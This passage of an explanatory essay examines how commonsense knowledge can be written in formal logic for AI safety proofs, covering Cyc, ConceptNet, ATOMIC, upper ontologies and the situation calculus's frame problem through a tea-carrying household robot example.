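# Describing the everyday world in formal logic: commonsense knowledge bases and what safety proofs would need

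## What a safety proof needs from a description of the world

Commonsense knowledge is the body of everyday facts that almost everyone knows and people rarely state. Davis and Marcus's review, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, gives three examples: sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot, not the pin; a father is taller than his baby son; and you can't make a salad from a polyester shirt. In *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (2017) defined commonsense knowledge roughly as what a typical seven-year-old knows about time, space, physical objects, living things, other people and society, excluding anything taught in school.

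Since the late 1950s, some AI researchers have tried to write commonsense knowledge down in formal logic so that a program could reason from it, mostly because they wanted more capable machines. The same kind of description is now also needed for proposals to prove mathematically that a machine will not hurt anyone. Such a proof has to mention people, objects, actions, causes and harm, so somebody has to describe them formally first.

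Davis credits the idea of using logic for common sense to John McCarthy and dates it to 1959. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes a hypothetical program, the "advice taker", that would work out the immediate consequences of whatever people told it. (McCarthy presented the paper in November 1958, according to a progress report he wrote with Minsky, and the printed version is variously dated 1959 and 1960.) In the paper's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts from sixteen premises, including at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), and should derive an instruction to walk to the car.

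### One formula about a hot cup

McCarthy's "at" is a predicate, a symbol for a property or a relation. Put names in its brackets and you get a statement that is true or false. To turn such statements into general rules one needs connectives (∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and quantifiers (∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is at least one"). With these one can write:

∀x (Cup(x) ∧ Hot(x) → CanBurn(x))

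This reads "for every thing x, if x is a cup and x is hot, then x can burn someone". We can take this formula as an axiom, which is a statement in logic that its author assumes is true without proof, and add two more axioms about a particular cup, c1: Cup(c1) and Hot(c1). Together, the three axioms entail CanBurn(c1), which means that CanBurn(c1) is true in every situation where the axioms are true. Without Hot(c1), the conclusion no longer follows, because the other two axioms are also true in a situation where c1 is cold and can't burn anyone.

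Theorem provers are programs that search for such conclusions mechanically. Davis describes a limitation they have in this logic, called first-order logic. A suitable algorithm will eventually prove any conclusion that follows from the axioms, though nobody can compute in advance how long it will take. But the algorithm may run forever if the conclusion doesn't follow, so when a prover is still running after a week, we can't tell whether the conclusion follows.

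### Symbols, labels and axioms

Formulas alone do not yet describe a kitchen. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of methods for translating English into logic, define an ontology as a bundle of three things: a set of formal symbols, a labelling that gives each symbol a plain-language meaning, and a set of axioms that constrain the symbols. For the hot cup, the symbols are Cup, Hot, CanBurn and c1. The labelling attaches "x is a cup" to Cup(x), and so on. The axioms are the three above. (Some authors use "ontology" for the symbols and labels alone.)

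A prover works with the symbols and the axioms. The labelling is for people. Brunello and colleagues take the sentence "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B", write it with the predicates Cube, Tet and LeftOf, and then rename these P1, P2 and R. The new formula is logically identical to the old one. The English-looking names were hints, and in their words "hints are not meanings". The same operation on the cup gives:

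∀x (P1(x) ∧ P2(x) → P3(x))

A prover derives P3(c1) from P1(c1) and P2(c1) by exactly the steps it used before. The formula no longer has any connection to crockery, and the prover never used one. The axiom is still true if P1 means "is a spoon", P2 means "is silver" and P3 means "is metal".

Programmers easily forget that a suggestive name adds nothing to what a program represents. In an essay that Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes, the AI researcher Drew McDermott proposed replacing such names with meaningless generated ones and checking whether the program still seems impressive. A diagram in which HAPPINESS is a kind of STATE-OF-MIND looks like psychology only until STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073.

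McCarthy ran into the problem as soon as he presented his paper. One of his premises was that "at" is transitive: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician in the audience, objected that this is false. If "at" means being in the immediate neighbourhood of something, repeated use of the rule puts everything next to everything else. McCarthy answered that "at" was only a convenient mnemonic for the relation between a place and a sub-place. The rule is true on that reading, but it is odd to call a person a sub-place of a desk, so Bar-Hillel arguably had a point. The paper labelled the symbol "x is at y", and the two men disagreed about what that phrase meant. The formula was the same on either reading, so a prover would have drawn the same conclusions from it whichever of them was right.

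The choice of symbols also limits what anyone can express later. Brunello and colleagues use the example "Every student passed some exam". Someone who formalizes it with a single predicate PassedSomeExam(x) cannot record which exam each student passed. Similarly, a description whose only term for injury is Scalded(p) cannot record what scalded p, when it happened, or whether a robot was involved.

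### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose a home robot carries hot tea across a room where a child is playing. How would one prove that it meets the requirement "the robot never scalds anyone"?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a scheme with three parts. The world model is a formal description of what happens in the world after each possible action: if the robot stops abruptly with a full cup, tea goes over the rim. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A first attempt for the tea might be

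∀p ∀t (Person(p) → ¬Scalds(robot, p, t))

or "for every person p and every time t, the robot does not scald p at t". The verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. At best it delivers a proof. Where a proof is out of reach, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

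A safety proof needs a world model. Without one, a verifier can check only how a robot's outputs depend on its inputs, for instance that no camera image ever leads to more than a certain speed. A scald is neither an input nor an output, so proving that the robot won't scald a child requires a model of how its motor commands could lead to that injury.

The finished proof is therefore about the model. If the children in the world model never run, the theorem covers only a home in which children never run. This applies whether the model is a simulator learned from data or a set of equations that engineers have checked against physics, and regardless of the dispute over how accurate a model of an open-ended setting can get.

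Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then one should believe that the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 small decisions while it crosses the room. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each decision, the guarantee is only about 37 per cent. Raising it to 99.9 per cent requires cutting the chance of error at each decision to about one in a million.

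### Usually right and always right

Most work on commonsense knowledge never aimed at figures like that. At Teddington, McCarthy said that his logic was meant to be faultless "although its premises cannot be guaranteed", and this mattered little for his purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) observes that a mathematical proof must cover every contingency, while practical reasoning ignores some of them. Someone planning a trip to the airport can reasonably disregard earthquakes and meteor strikes, and often even a crash on the motorway. Despite his objections, Bar-Hillel granted that people often reach right conclusions from false premises.

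A commonsense knowledge base, a stored collection of facts and rules that a program can query or reason from, is useful if it is usually right, even if it has some errors and gaps. Cyc is the largest that people have built by hand. Davis and Marcus describe everyday conclusions as reasonable given what one knows, but not guaranteed to be correct. They also suspect that everyday knowledge has a long tail: a few facts come up constantly, and a vast number hardly ever do. For example, a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but few texts mention this and few waiters need to know it on a given evening. Davis and Marcus also imagine a cleaning robot that meets a cat and must not drive over it, vacuum it up or tidy it onto a shelf. A knowledge base can lack the fact about the shelf and still be good.

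The axioms in a safety proof must be consistent with one another, be true in every situation the machine will meet, cover every way harm can arise, and be linked to the machine's sensor readings.

Consistency matters because axioms that contradict each other entail every conclusion. There is no situation in which all of them are true, so any conclusion is trivially "true in every such situation". Suppose one engineer writes that every thermos is a cup and that no cup has a seal, another writes that every thermos has a seal, and there is a thermos in the kitchen. A prover can then derive that the robot never scalds anyone. It can also derive that the robot scalds everyone, but nobody will have asked it to prove that. In a knowledge base, the same contradiction may go unnoticed for years, since a program that answers one question at a time may never use both engineers' statements together.

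Whether an axiom is true depends on the particular place where the robot works. "Tea in a level cup does not spill" is an excellent rule of thumb, but it is false when a child runs into the robot's arm. The usual fix is a weaker claim, such as "Within the next second the child may move up to ten metres in any direction", which is true of every child because no child is that fast. A model built from such axioms is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way, with a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that checks the specification against each one. However, a proof may then become impossible, because if the child might be anywhere, there may be no way of carrying tea that passes the check.

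Completeness is easier to get wrong without noticing. If the axioms merely leave out some way for tea to scald a person, nothing rules that way out, so the proof that tea never scalds anyone fails, which is safe. But to make the proof succeed, somebody has to add an axiom such as "tea reaches a person only if the cup tips". This axiom wrongly rules out a child climbing on a chair and drinking from the cup, and the proof succeeds anyway. Davis counts the assumption that the objects one knows about are all the relevant ones as plausible reasoning, not deduction. He gives the example of a drawing of three toy blocks, where the viewer assumes that no fourth block is hidden behind the third. A robot that assumes no child is hidden behind the sofa is also guessing, even if the rest of the argument is rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues include completeness in their definition by stating that the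 world model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification.

The remaining problem is connecting the symbols to sensor readings. For Davis, a symbol has a meaning in the real world if a human reader of the knowledge base can say what it means, so a labelling is enough. But the robot has no human reader to tell it when Hot(c1) becomes true, and a label such as "x is a person" only connects a symbol to more words. Software has to identify the people in the room from camera images and temperature readings. If it classifies a child asleep under a blanket as a cushion, the robot won't apply any theorem about people to that child.

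### "The robot never scalds anyone"

Household robots are among the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give for their scheme. The specification there includes "navigating safely around people, ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the world model consists of various layouts of homes, the household tasks and constraints on the robot's behaviour. It is a sketch a few lines long, and the specification is still in English. Turning the tea requirement into logic means settling at least these words:

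- "Robot." The arm and the wheels belong to it, but does the cup, once the robot has set it down on a low table and driven off?
- "Never." Until the tea is cold, until the next charge, or for as long as the machine exists? This may be the easiest of the four. Davis judged in 2017 that time was the only commonsense domain whose representation was close to a solved problem.
- "Scalds." The word covers a hot liquid, contact with skin, a temperature, a duration and an injury. It also covers a cause, since the requirement is about what the robot does and not about every accident in the house. Dalrymple and colleagues say plainly that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, and that "harm" has borderline cases on which people disagree.
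- "Anyone." The child, certainly, and also the visitor who walks in halfway through, whom no one had listed when the robot set out.

The world model needs to include tea, cups, carrying, spilling, floors, reaching and play, even though none of these appear in the requirement, because they are how a scald would happen.

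## What can be reused: Cyc, ConceptNet and shared ontologies

Writing the axioms for tea, cups, floors and children from scratch would be slow, so it makes sense to check first whether they already exist. Several groups have built large stores of everyday knowledge since 1984. Cyc consists mainly of logical axioms that specialists wrote by hand. ConceptNet and ATOMIC consist of short statements, many of them from members of the public. BFO, DOLCE and SUMO are upper ontologies, which define the most general categories, such as object, process and quality, for many specialised ontologies to share.

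### Cyc: the plan and the bill

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started Cyc in 1984 with Mary Shepherd. He thought programs would need common sense before they could acquire knowledge by reading, which many AI researchers then hoped they would soon do. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives the example of a sentence in which a woman pours water into a kettle and, once it whistles, pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so anyone translating the sentence into Japanese has to know that the water is cold the first time and hot the second.

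Lenat planned to get around the problem by having people write about a million axioms by hand. He expected that a program with that much knowledge could start collecting the rest by reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s. In a plan published in 1985, he, Mayank Prakash and Shepherd estimated that the hand-coding would take about 150 person-years. He later wrote that he and Shepherd knew they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

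By 1995 the Cyc team had put in a person-century of work and entered roughly a million axioms, using about 100,000 concepts. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives later totals of tens of millions of hand-written assertions and 2,000 person-years. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* puts the cost at 200 million dollars and the knowledge base at 30 million "rules". A different version of Liu's abstract, quoted in the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), has "assertions" instead of "rules".

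A concept is a basic term such as "nitrogen". Liquid nitrogen isn't counted separately, because Cyc can build that term as LiquidForm(nitrogen). An assertion is any statement in the knowledge base, and a rule is an assertion that applies generally. Lenat and Marcus say that almost all the hand-written assertions are general, so the counts of assertions and rules may be nearly the same here. The total excludes most particular facts, because Cyc looks them up in outside databases or on the web. It also excludes the conclusions that Cyc can derive, which run to trillions of trillions within a few steps.

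Even a careful count of assertions is a poor guide to how much a knowledge base covers, and Lenat called the exact number a red herring. Cyc has terms for about a thousand occupations. It would take another million assertions to record pair by pair that surgeons are rarely masons, doctors are rarely plumbers and so on. Cyc instead has one general assertion that occupations rarely overlap, plus about a thousand exceptions such as "surgeons are doctors".

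The totals are more informative about the plan itself. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, the team spent about 12 minutes per axiom up to 1995, and about 8 minutes per assertion over the whole project. If Cyc had begun collecting knowledge by itself in the mid-1990s, the second figure should be far smaller. The comparison is rough because the staff also wrote software and worked for clients.

### From a horse's head to an axiom

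Lenat and Marcus describe how the staff of Cycorp, Lenat's company, found commonsense knowledge to write down. They took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In one example, somebody leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". The head has to be the horse's, but if the sentence had "roof" instead of "head", the roof would have to be the barn's. So the knowledge base needs to include the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but not heads.

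The staff then made each statement as general as they could while keeping it usually true. They changed "horses have heads" to "animals have heads", and added that anything with a head has only one. Lenat and Marcus mention hydras, Cerberus and the occasional two-headed calf or child as exceptions. The staff also generalised "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts".

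That last rule is useful because it also covers cups and handles. But it is false for two rooms separated by a wall if the floor plan lists the wall as part of both. A program that answers questions about horses will never encounter this problem, but in a proof about a robot that carries tea from the kitchen to the living room, the rule would contradict the floor plan, with the same result as the two engineers' statements about the thermos.

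### True by default

Almost everything in Cyc is a default rule, which holds unless something unusual is known. Lenat and Marcus show how this affects a conclusion by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that people love their children, that a daughter is one of a person's children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant, and that happy people smile. It also has a rule that people who see an event know who is doing what. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction after about half a dozen steps.

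Every step is valid, and theorem provers commonly work this way too. However, some parents don't smile, so Lenat and Marcus put "theorem proving" in quotation marks and call the result a strong argument. If each of the six rules holds in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, then all six hold together in about 74 per cent. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually-true steps can go wrong, and report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long.

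Lenat's team at first assigned every rule a probability, which might have repaired this, but later abandoned the approach. Nobody knew the real figures, so people invented numbers like 0.99982 and used the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule override another. With dozens of people doing this for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable. Cyc now mostly records only that one assertion is less likely than another. Nobody can calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm from such comparisons, so Cyc can't supply even the weaker guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues accept.

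Default rules also conflict. Lenat and Marcus imagine Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but in this example most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and gives priority to the more specific argument, so it concludes that Fred speaks Basque. If nobody had entered the rule about Vitoria, Cyc would have answered Spanish, with an argument that looked sound. For the tea robot, the general rule might be that a cup on a table is safe, and the missing rule might be that a cup within a toddler's reach is not.

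### Contexts

Another of Lenat's examples of everyday knowledge is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Exceptions include heart surgery and total darkness. Cyc handles such cases by putting each assertion into one or more contexts, also called microtheories, which are collections of assertions that rest on the same assumptions. The assertion about noses belongs to a context with adequate light, so it doesn't contradict "you cannot see anything" in the context of darkness. To use an assertion in a different context, Cyc has to bring along any assumptions that the new context doesn't share.

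Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023. Some are special cases of others. For example, Canadian professional hockey is a special case of both hockey and Canadian sports. Some are fictional, so Cyc can list several Jedi in the *Star Wars* context and still answer that there are none in the real world.

Designers of a safety proof could use something like this, because they have to state where their axioms are true. Lenat describes one everyday context in which all the people are more or less healthy, sane, sighted and "non-babies", and the light is adequate. Anyone who borrowed its axioms for the tea robot would see that they stop applying when a baby crawls in or someone switches off the lamp.

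But such a list is never complete. Lenat and Marcus point out that one could go on describing a single car accident forever, down to the position of each blade of grass, and that most of this will never be stated. Nothing in the knowledge base distinguishes harmless omissions, like the grass, from ones that might do harm, like the baby.

Cyc also uses contexts to handle contradictions. When a new axiom seems to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the person entering it, who can then move the two into separate contexts. Lenat and Marcus think such clashes are usually good because they expose hidden assumptions. But separating axioms this way means that Cyc as a whole contains contradictions by design, so an engineer who combines axioms from several contexts has to recheck them for consistency.

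### 1,100 reasoners and no theorem prover

Lenat wanted Cyc's language, CycL, to express almost anything that people say to each other, including what one government wants another to believe. That takes more than first-order logic, and general-purpose proof search in such a language is extremely slow. Cyc therefore stores many assertions in several forms and has special-purpose modules that work on them. It had 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023.

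One module deals with chains of "is located in" relations. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links. The module looks up the answer in a table that Cyc computed in advance. Another module solves quadratic equations, and another balances chemical equations. For each question, Cyc runs the most efficient module that can make some progress, then does the same with the rest of the problem, until it has an answer or runs out of time.

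Cyc used its general prover only as a last resort. Lenat says in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team had switched it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

He had already written in 1995 that the project had given up completeness of inference, meaning that Cyc doesn't find every conclusion that follows from its axioms. That is sensible for answering questions but awkward for a safety check. If an engineer asks whether the tea can reach the child and Cyc finds no way, there may be none, or Cyc may have had no module that fitted the problem. The engineer would have to export the relevant axioms to an ordinary prover, and simplify them if that prover can't handle CycL.

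Cyc records every step of an argument, along with the source of each fact and rule. A safety engineer would want to keep this feature because it lets an inspector find the exact premise to object to.

### Did Cyc work?

In 1995 Lenat had a prototype that searched personnel tables for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to explain why it selected each patient.

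Lenat and Marcus describe another project with the clinic, in which researchers had statistical links between mutations and diseases, but most of the links were noise. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each link. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis, and it implied that the patient should also have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. These are good uses for default rules because a doctor or a database can catch a wrong answer afterwards, whereas the tea robot's mistake would be discovered only when someone was scalded.

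Outsiders have had little other evidence by which to judge Cyc. Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contains and can do. In an essay described in its abstract as an obituary, Liu concludes that Cyc "failed to reach intellectual maturity" and perhaps never will. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in it and says Cycorp's secrecy and insularity have made matters worse.

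The paper by Lenat and Marcus is the best available defence of Cyc. It came out on 31 July 2023, shortly before Lenat died, and Marcus recalls in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that Lenat pressed to get it published. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, such as explaining its answers and revising them when new information arrives. They say that Cycorp has found engineering solutions for all 16, and that language models struggled with most. They tested the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Bard, so that half of the comparison is out of date. They concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not deep or broad enough, that Cyc is often too slow, and that it understands English less well than the chatbots did. They recommend combining the two kinds of system.

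Liu's argument is stronger if Cyc is judged by Lenat's own forecast. Lenat expected Cyc to be learning by itself from the mid-1990s, but in 2023 people were still checking each new axiom by hand. Lenat and Marcus make a reasonable case for conclusions that people can audit. But they require only that an axiom be true by default, so even if they are right, Cyc's axioms would need rewriting before a safety proof could rely on them.

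Cycorp still sells Cyc, advertising it for hospital operations, supply chains and company-wide stores of knowledge. In *The Next Generation of AI*, the company also offers to preserve what employees know before they retire. Researchers have more trouble obtaining Cyc. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) wanted to include it in the comparison of knowledge bases in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, but couldn't because Cycorp had discontinued the research licence and a commercial one cost over a million dollars. OpenCyc, a free version with a small fraction of the content, has not been distributed since 2017. Its ontology survives in other open projects, including ConceptNet.

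### ConceptNet and ATOMIC

ConceptNet is free and much simpler than Cyc. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a network of words and phrases connected by labelled links. Each link is a triple, such as (dog, HasA, tail). The project began with Open Mind Common Sense, a website where volunteers contributed everyday facts, and later added data from dictionaries, online games that collect common knowledge, and part of OpenCyc. Version 5.5 has over 21 million links between 8 million words and phrases, with 36 core relations.

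Most of this isn't commonsense knowledge in the sense that matters here. About 18 million of the links come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary, including links such as "leaves" being a form of "leaf". Hwang and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the 3.4 million English triples in version 5.7 were about word meanings or about one thing being a kind of another. They kept 172,000, or one in twenty, for their own collection.

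That collection extends *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), a set of 877,000 if-then descriptions of everyday events. For example, if you compliment someone, they will probably return the compliment. Hwang and colleagues added descriptions of physical objects and of obstacles to events, and paid people online to come up with most of them.

They also measured accuracy by drawing 3,000 random triples from each of four collections and taking the majority judgment of three paid workers on each triple.

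| Collection | Triples | How people made it | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 1.33 million | Crowd workers, plus parts of ATOMIC and ConceptNet | 91.3% |
| ConceptNet (commonsense part) | a small part of 3.4 million in English | Volunteers, games and existing databases | 88.6% |
| ATOMIC | about 880,000 | Crowd workers | 88.5% |
| TransOMCS | 18.48 million | Automatic extraction from web text | 41.7% |

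Workers could rate a triple "always/often", "sometimes/likely", "farfetched/never" or "invalid", and the first two ratings both counted as accepted. So 91.3 per cent is the share of triples that are at least sometimes true, and the study has no figure for those that are always true. The workers rejected another 6.5 per cent, which would be about 86,000 triples across the whole of ATOMIC 2020.

There is a more basic problem than accuracy. To use the triple (knife, UsedFor, cutting) as a premise, somebody has to turn it into a formula. One candidate is

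∀x (Knife(x) → ∃e (Cutting(e) ∧ Uses(e, x)))

or "for every knife x, there is some act of cutting that uses x". This is false of a knife that nobody ever takes out of the drawer. Replacing "every knife" with "some knife" makes it true, but then it entails nothing about the knife on the counter. The contributor probably meant that people typically cut things with knives, or that manufacturers make them for that purpose. Neither of these entails that a particular knife will cut, or that it won't land on somebody's foot.

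The words in a triple are also ambiguous. A ConceptNet node is usually a plain word with all its meanings, so "cup" stands for a drinking vessel, a trophy and a quantity of flour. Speer and colleagues chose this because ordinary text has the same ambiguity and such terms are easy to extract from it.

A triple can also relate only two things. Lenat's team began with a similar notation and found it awkward even for "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three cities. A rule about scalding has to relate a liquid, its temperature, someone's skin and the length of contact.

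None of this matters for what Speer, Hwang and their colleagues wanted to do, because a false triple is one bad example among a great many good ones. Speer and colleagues used ConceptNet to improve numerical representations of word meaning, and reached 56.1 per cent on analogy questions from an American college entrance test, slightly below the average human candidate. Hwang and colleagues trained language models on their own triples to produce new ones.

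Hwang and colleagues believe that hand-built collections will never cover every situation, and they found that each collection contained a lot that the others lacked. Biologists use similar evidence to estimate animal populations. If two surveys of a lake turn up mostly different fish, there are probably many more that neither survey caught. The collections were partly meant to cover different kinds of knowledge, though, so their differences are weaker evidence that many facts are missing from all of them. Coverage is also uneven within ATOMIC 2020, which has 106,658 triples about what can hinder an event but only 376 with the relation "Causes".

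### Upper ontologies

An upper ontology is meant to make separate descriptions compatible, and contains nothing about specific things such as tea. If a kitchen ontology and an injury ontology both classify a spill as a process, a prover can combine their axioms.

BFO (Basic Formal Ontology), developed by Barry Smith and others, divides everything into what persists through time, such as a cup or its colour, and what unfolds in time, such as a spill. DOLCE (Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering), developed by a group of Italian researchers, makes a similar division. SUMO (Suggested Upper Merged Ontology), which Ian Niles and Adam Pease presented in 2001, first separates physical from abstract things, then divides the physical ones into objects and processes. SUMO is far larger than BFO, and researchers have used theorem provers to look for contradictions among its axioms.

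An international standard, ISO/IEC 21838, sets out what an upper ontology must provide. It has separate parts for BFO and DOLCE, so it doesn't establish a single set of categories.

Each term in BFO is meant to stand for something that exists, as far as science can tell. DOLCE is meant to capture the categories behind ordinary language and human common sense, and its formulas range over things that are merely possible. The difference matters for the tea robot because a safety proof is mostly about scalds that never happen. A formula in DOLCE can refer to a possible scald. This isn't allowed in BFO, where one says instead that the tea has a disposition to scald, which it has whether or not it ever touches anyone. Translating an axiom from one ontology to the other therefore takes more than renaming its symbols.

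Upper ontologies have done best in narrow fields, above all in biomedicine, where the OBO Foundry, a group of projects, uses BFO as a common top level. Scientists use these ontologies largely to label data, so that a search for one term finds matching results in many databases. Broad, stable categories work well for labeling, which requires much less of the axioms than a proof does. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) notes that even biomedicine needs more expressive descriptions than current resources offer. For example, a drug may make a gene more active in one context and less active in another, and many statements doctors reason from are less certain than established facts.

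### The 2025 proposal

Chaudhri and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop at the 2025 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), where more than 50 researchers discussed what a successor to Cyc should look like. They argue that AI still lacks a general source of knowledge that people can both check and easily obtain. Large commercial databases such as Google's cover named people, places and organisations but leave out common sense. Language models answer questions about the world very well, but their knowledge is implicit and has no formal guarantees. Cyc and Wolfram|Alpha, a commercial question-answering system, are too closed for an outside community to build on. As a result, each robotics project writes its own description of the world.

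Even good descriptions tend to stay in the notation their authors chose, because there is no easy way to translate between notations. Fewer students are entering the field, and some of its members worry that universities won't replace the people who now teach it.

The workshop proposed a website like Hugging Face, where developers share machine-learning models. People would publish modules of knowledge under a permissive open-source licence, and an engineer could install one with a single command, like a Python library. Each formal statement would come with its source and the context in which it applies. A non-profit foundation would run the site. To write a module, contributors would list the concepts in a field, draft rough axioms for all of them, and refine these over several rounds. Language models could help with the drafting, and people would check the results.

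An open licence would remove the obstacle that kept Cyc out of Hwang and colleagues' comparison, and outsiders could find and report false axioms. But combining modules by different authors can easily lead to contradictions and misunderstandings. Chaudhri and colleagues themselves give the example of "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol", where "contains" has two meanings. Suppose a module about kitchens has the rule that when a thing tips over, whatever it contains comes out. If an engineer adds a module about food which states that tea contains caffeine, the two modules together imply that caffeine comes out of the tea when the tea tips over.

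In their proposal, Chaudhri and colleagues ask contributors to maintain consistency "whenever possible", which is reasonable for a shared library but too weak for a proof. They also focus on modules that improve performance on particular tasks, although some participants argued that a body of knowledge has value by itself. Such a module can raise a robot's average performance and still contain a false axiom. As of September 2025 the library was still a plan, and Chaudhri and colleagues say much work remains before it becomes even a research programme.

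### What the tea robot could use

From Cyc, an engineer could borrow ways of writing things down. The example of the first step treats the walking as a thing in its own right, with a performer. In the same style, "the robot scalds p" becomes

∃e (is-a(e, Event) ∧ action(e, Scalding) ∧ performer(e, robot) ∧ victim(e, p))

or "there is an event e, e is a scalding, the robot performs it and p is its victim". One can now add the time, the liquid or the part of the body as further conditions on e, which the bare predicate Scalded(p) didn't allow. Lenat's 1995 article also has a rule that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. The same distinction applies to tea and cups, and the robot's world model will need it as soon as half the tea is on the floor. Whether Cyc also has rules about toddlers and hot drinks is something that only Cycorp and its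 customers can look up.

BFO, DOLCE or SUMO would give the engineer a place to put each new term. The cup is an object, the spill is a process, and the temperature is a quality of the tea. These categories prevent some mistakes, such as treating the temperature as an ingredient, and would make it easier to use axioms about injuries that someone else wrote.

The engineer could use ConceptNet and ATOMIC as a checklist of possible accidents. Hwang and colleagues asked their workers for unusual but feasible uses of everyday objects, and one answer was to wear a popcorn bucket as a hat. A child might well try this with a teacup. Going through a few thousand such answers, along with the triples about what can hinder an event, should turn up accidents that the engineer hadn't thought of. Each accident would still need a proper axiom, and the engineer could still have missed some.

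The remaining axioms are about one particular home, so somebody has to go there and measure how far this tea travels when this cup tips over, how fast the child runs, and how high the child can reach.

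## Writing down actions and change

Measurements describe a home at one moment. After the robot picks up the cup, some of those facts are no longer true. The logic used so far can't record this change, because an axiom such as Holding(c1) is true without reference to any time.

### Situations and actions

McCarthy's situation calculus avoids this problem by specifying the situation in which each changeable fact, or fluent, holds. For example, Holding(c1, s) means that the robot is holding cup c1 in situation s. S0 is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s.

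Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, a set of lecture slides, use a robot that picks things up and drops them. Their version needs only small changes for the tea robot, which has the actions pickup(x), carry(x, p) and putdown(x), where p is the place to which it carries x. After picking up the cup and carrying it to the living room, the robot is in the situation

do(carry(c1, livingRoom), do(pickup(c1), S0))

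which one reads from the inside out. A precondition axiom gives the circumstances in which an action is possible:

Poss(pickup(x), s) ↔ (∀z ¬Holding(z, s)) ∧ ¬Heavy(x) ∧ NextTo(x, s)

or "the robot can pick up x exactly when it is holding nothing, x is not too heavy and the robot is next to x". (The sign ↔ means "if and only if", and a variable without a quantifier stands for everything.) Effect axioms give the changes that an action makes:

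Holding(x, do(pickup(x), s))
¬Holding(x, do(putdown(x), s))
At(x, p, do(carry(x, p), s))

The axioms don't entail that the robot is still holding the cup when the robot arrives in the living room, though it obviously is. They are also true if the cup arrives but the robot has somehow let go of it on the way.

### The frame problem

To get the obvious conclusion, one has to add that carrying things doesn't make the robot let go of them:

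Holding(x, s) → Holding(x, do(carry(y, p), s))

A frame axiom states that an action leaves a fact unchanged. A description needs a great many of them, because most actions leave most facts unchanged. Brachman and Levesque point out that an object keeps its colour when people open a door, use the phone or elect a new Prime Minister of Canada.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* traces the name "frame problem" to a 1969 paper by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. They were trying to prove that someone who looks up a number in the phone book and dials it will get into a conversation. The proof failed because their axioms didn't entail that the person still had the telephone after looking up the number.

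Suppose the tea robot's description has 30 actions and 50 fluents, which makes 1,500 action-fluent pairs. If each action changes three fluents, we need 90 axioms for the changes and 1,410 frame axioms for the fluents that each action leaves unchanged. Brachman and Levesque would count about twice as many frame axioms, because they write one for when a fluent stays true and another for when it stays false.

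A false frame axiom is worse than a missing one, which can only make the proof fail. "Carrying a cup does not change how full it is" looks as plausible as the other 1,409, but a prover can use it to derive the false conclusion that carrying a cup never spills tea.

### One axiom for each fluent

In *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, Reiter (1991) offered what he called "a simple solution (sometimes)", which gives each fluent a single axiom covering every action. Brachman and Levesque derive this axiom in a few steps, shown below for Holding.

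One starts by rewriting the effect axioms so that the action is a variable:

a = pickup(x) → Holding(x, do(a, s))
a = putdown(x) → ¬Holding(x, do(a, s))

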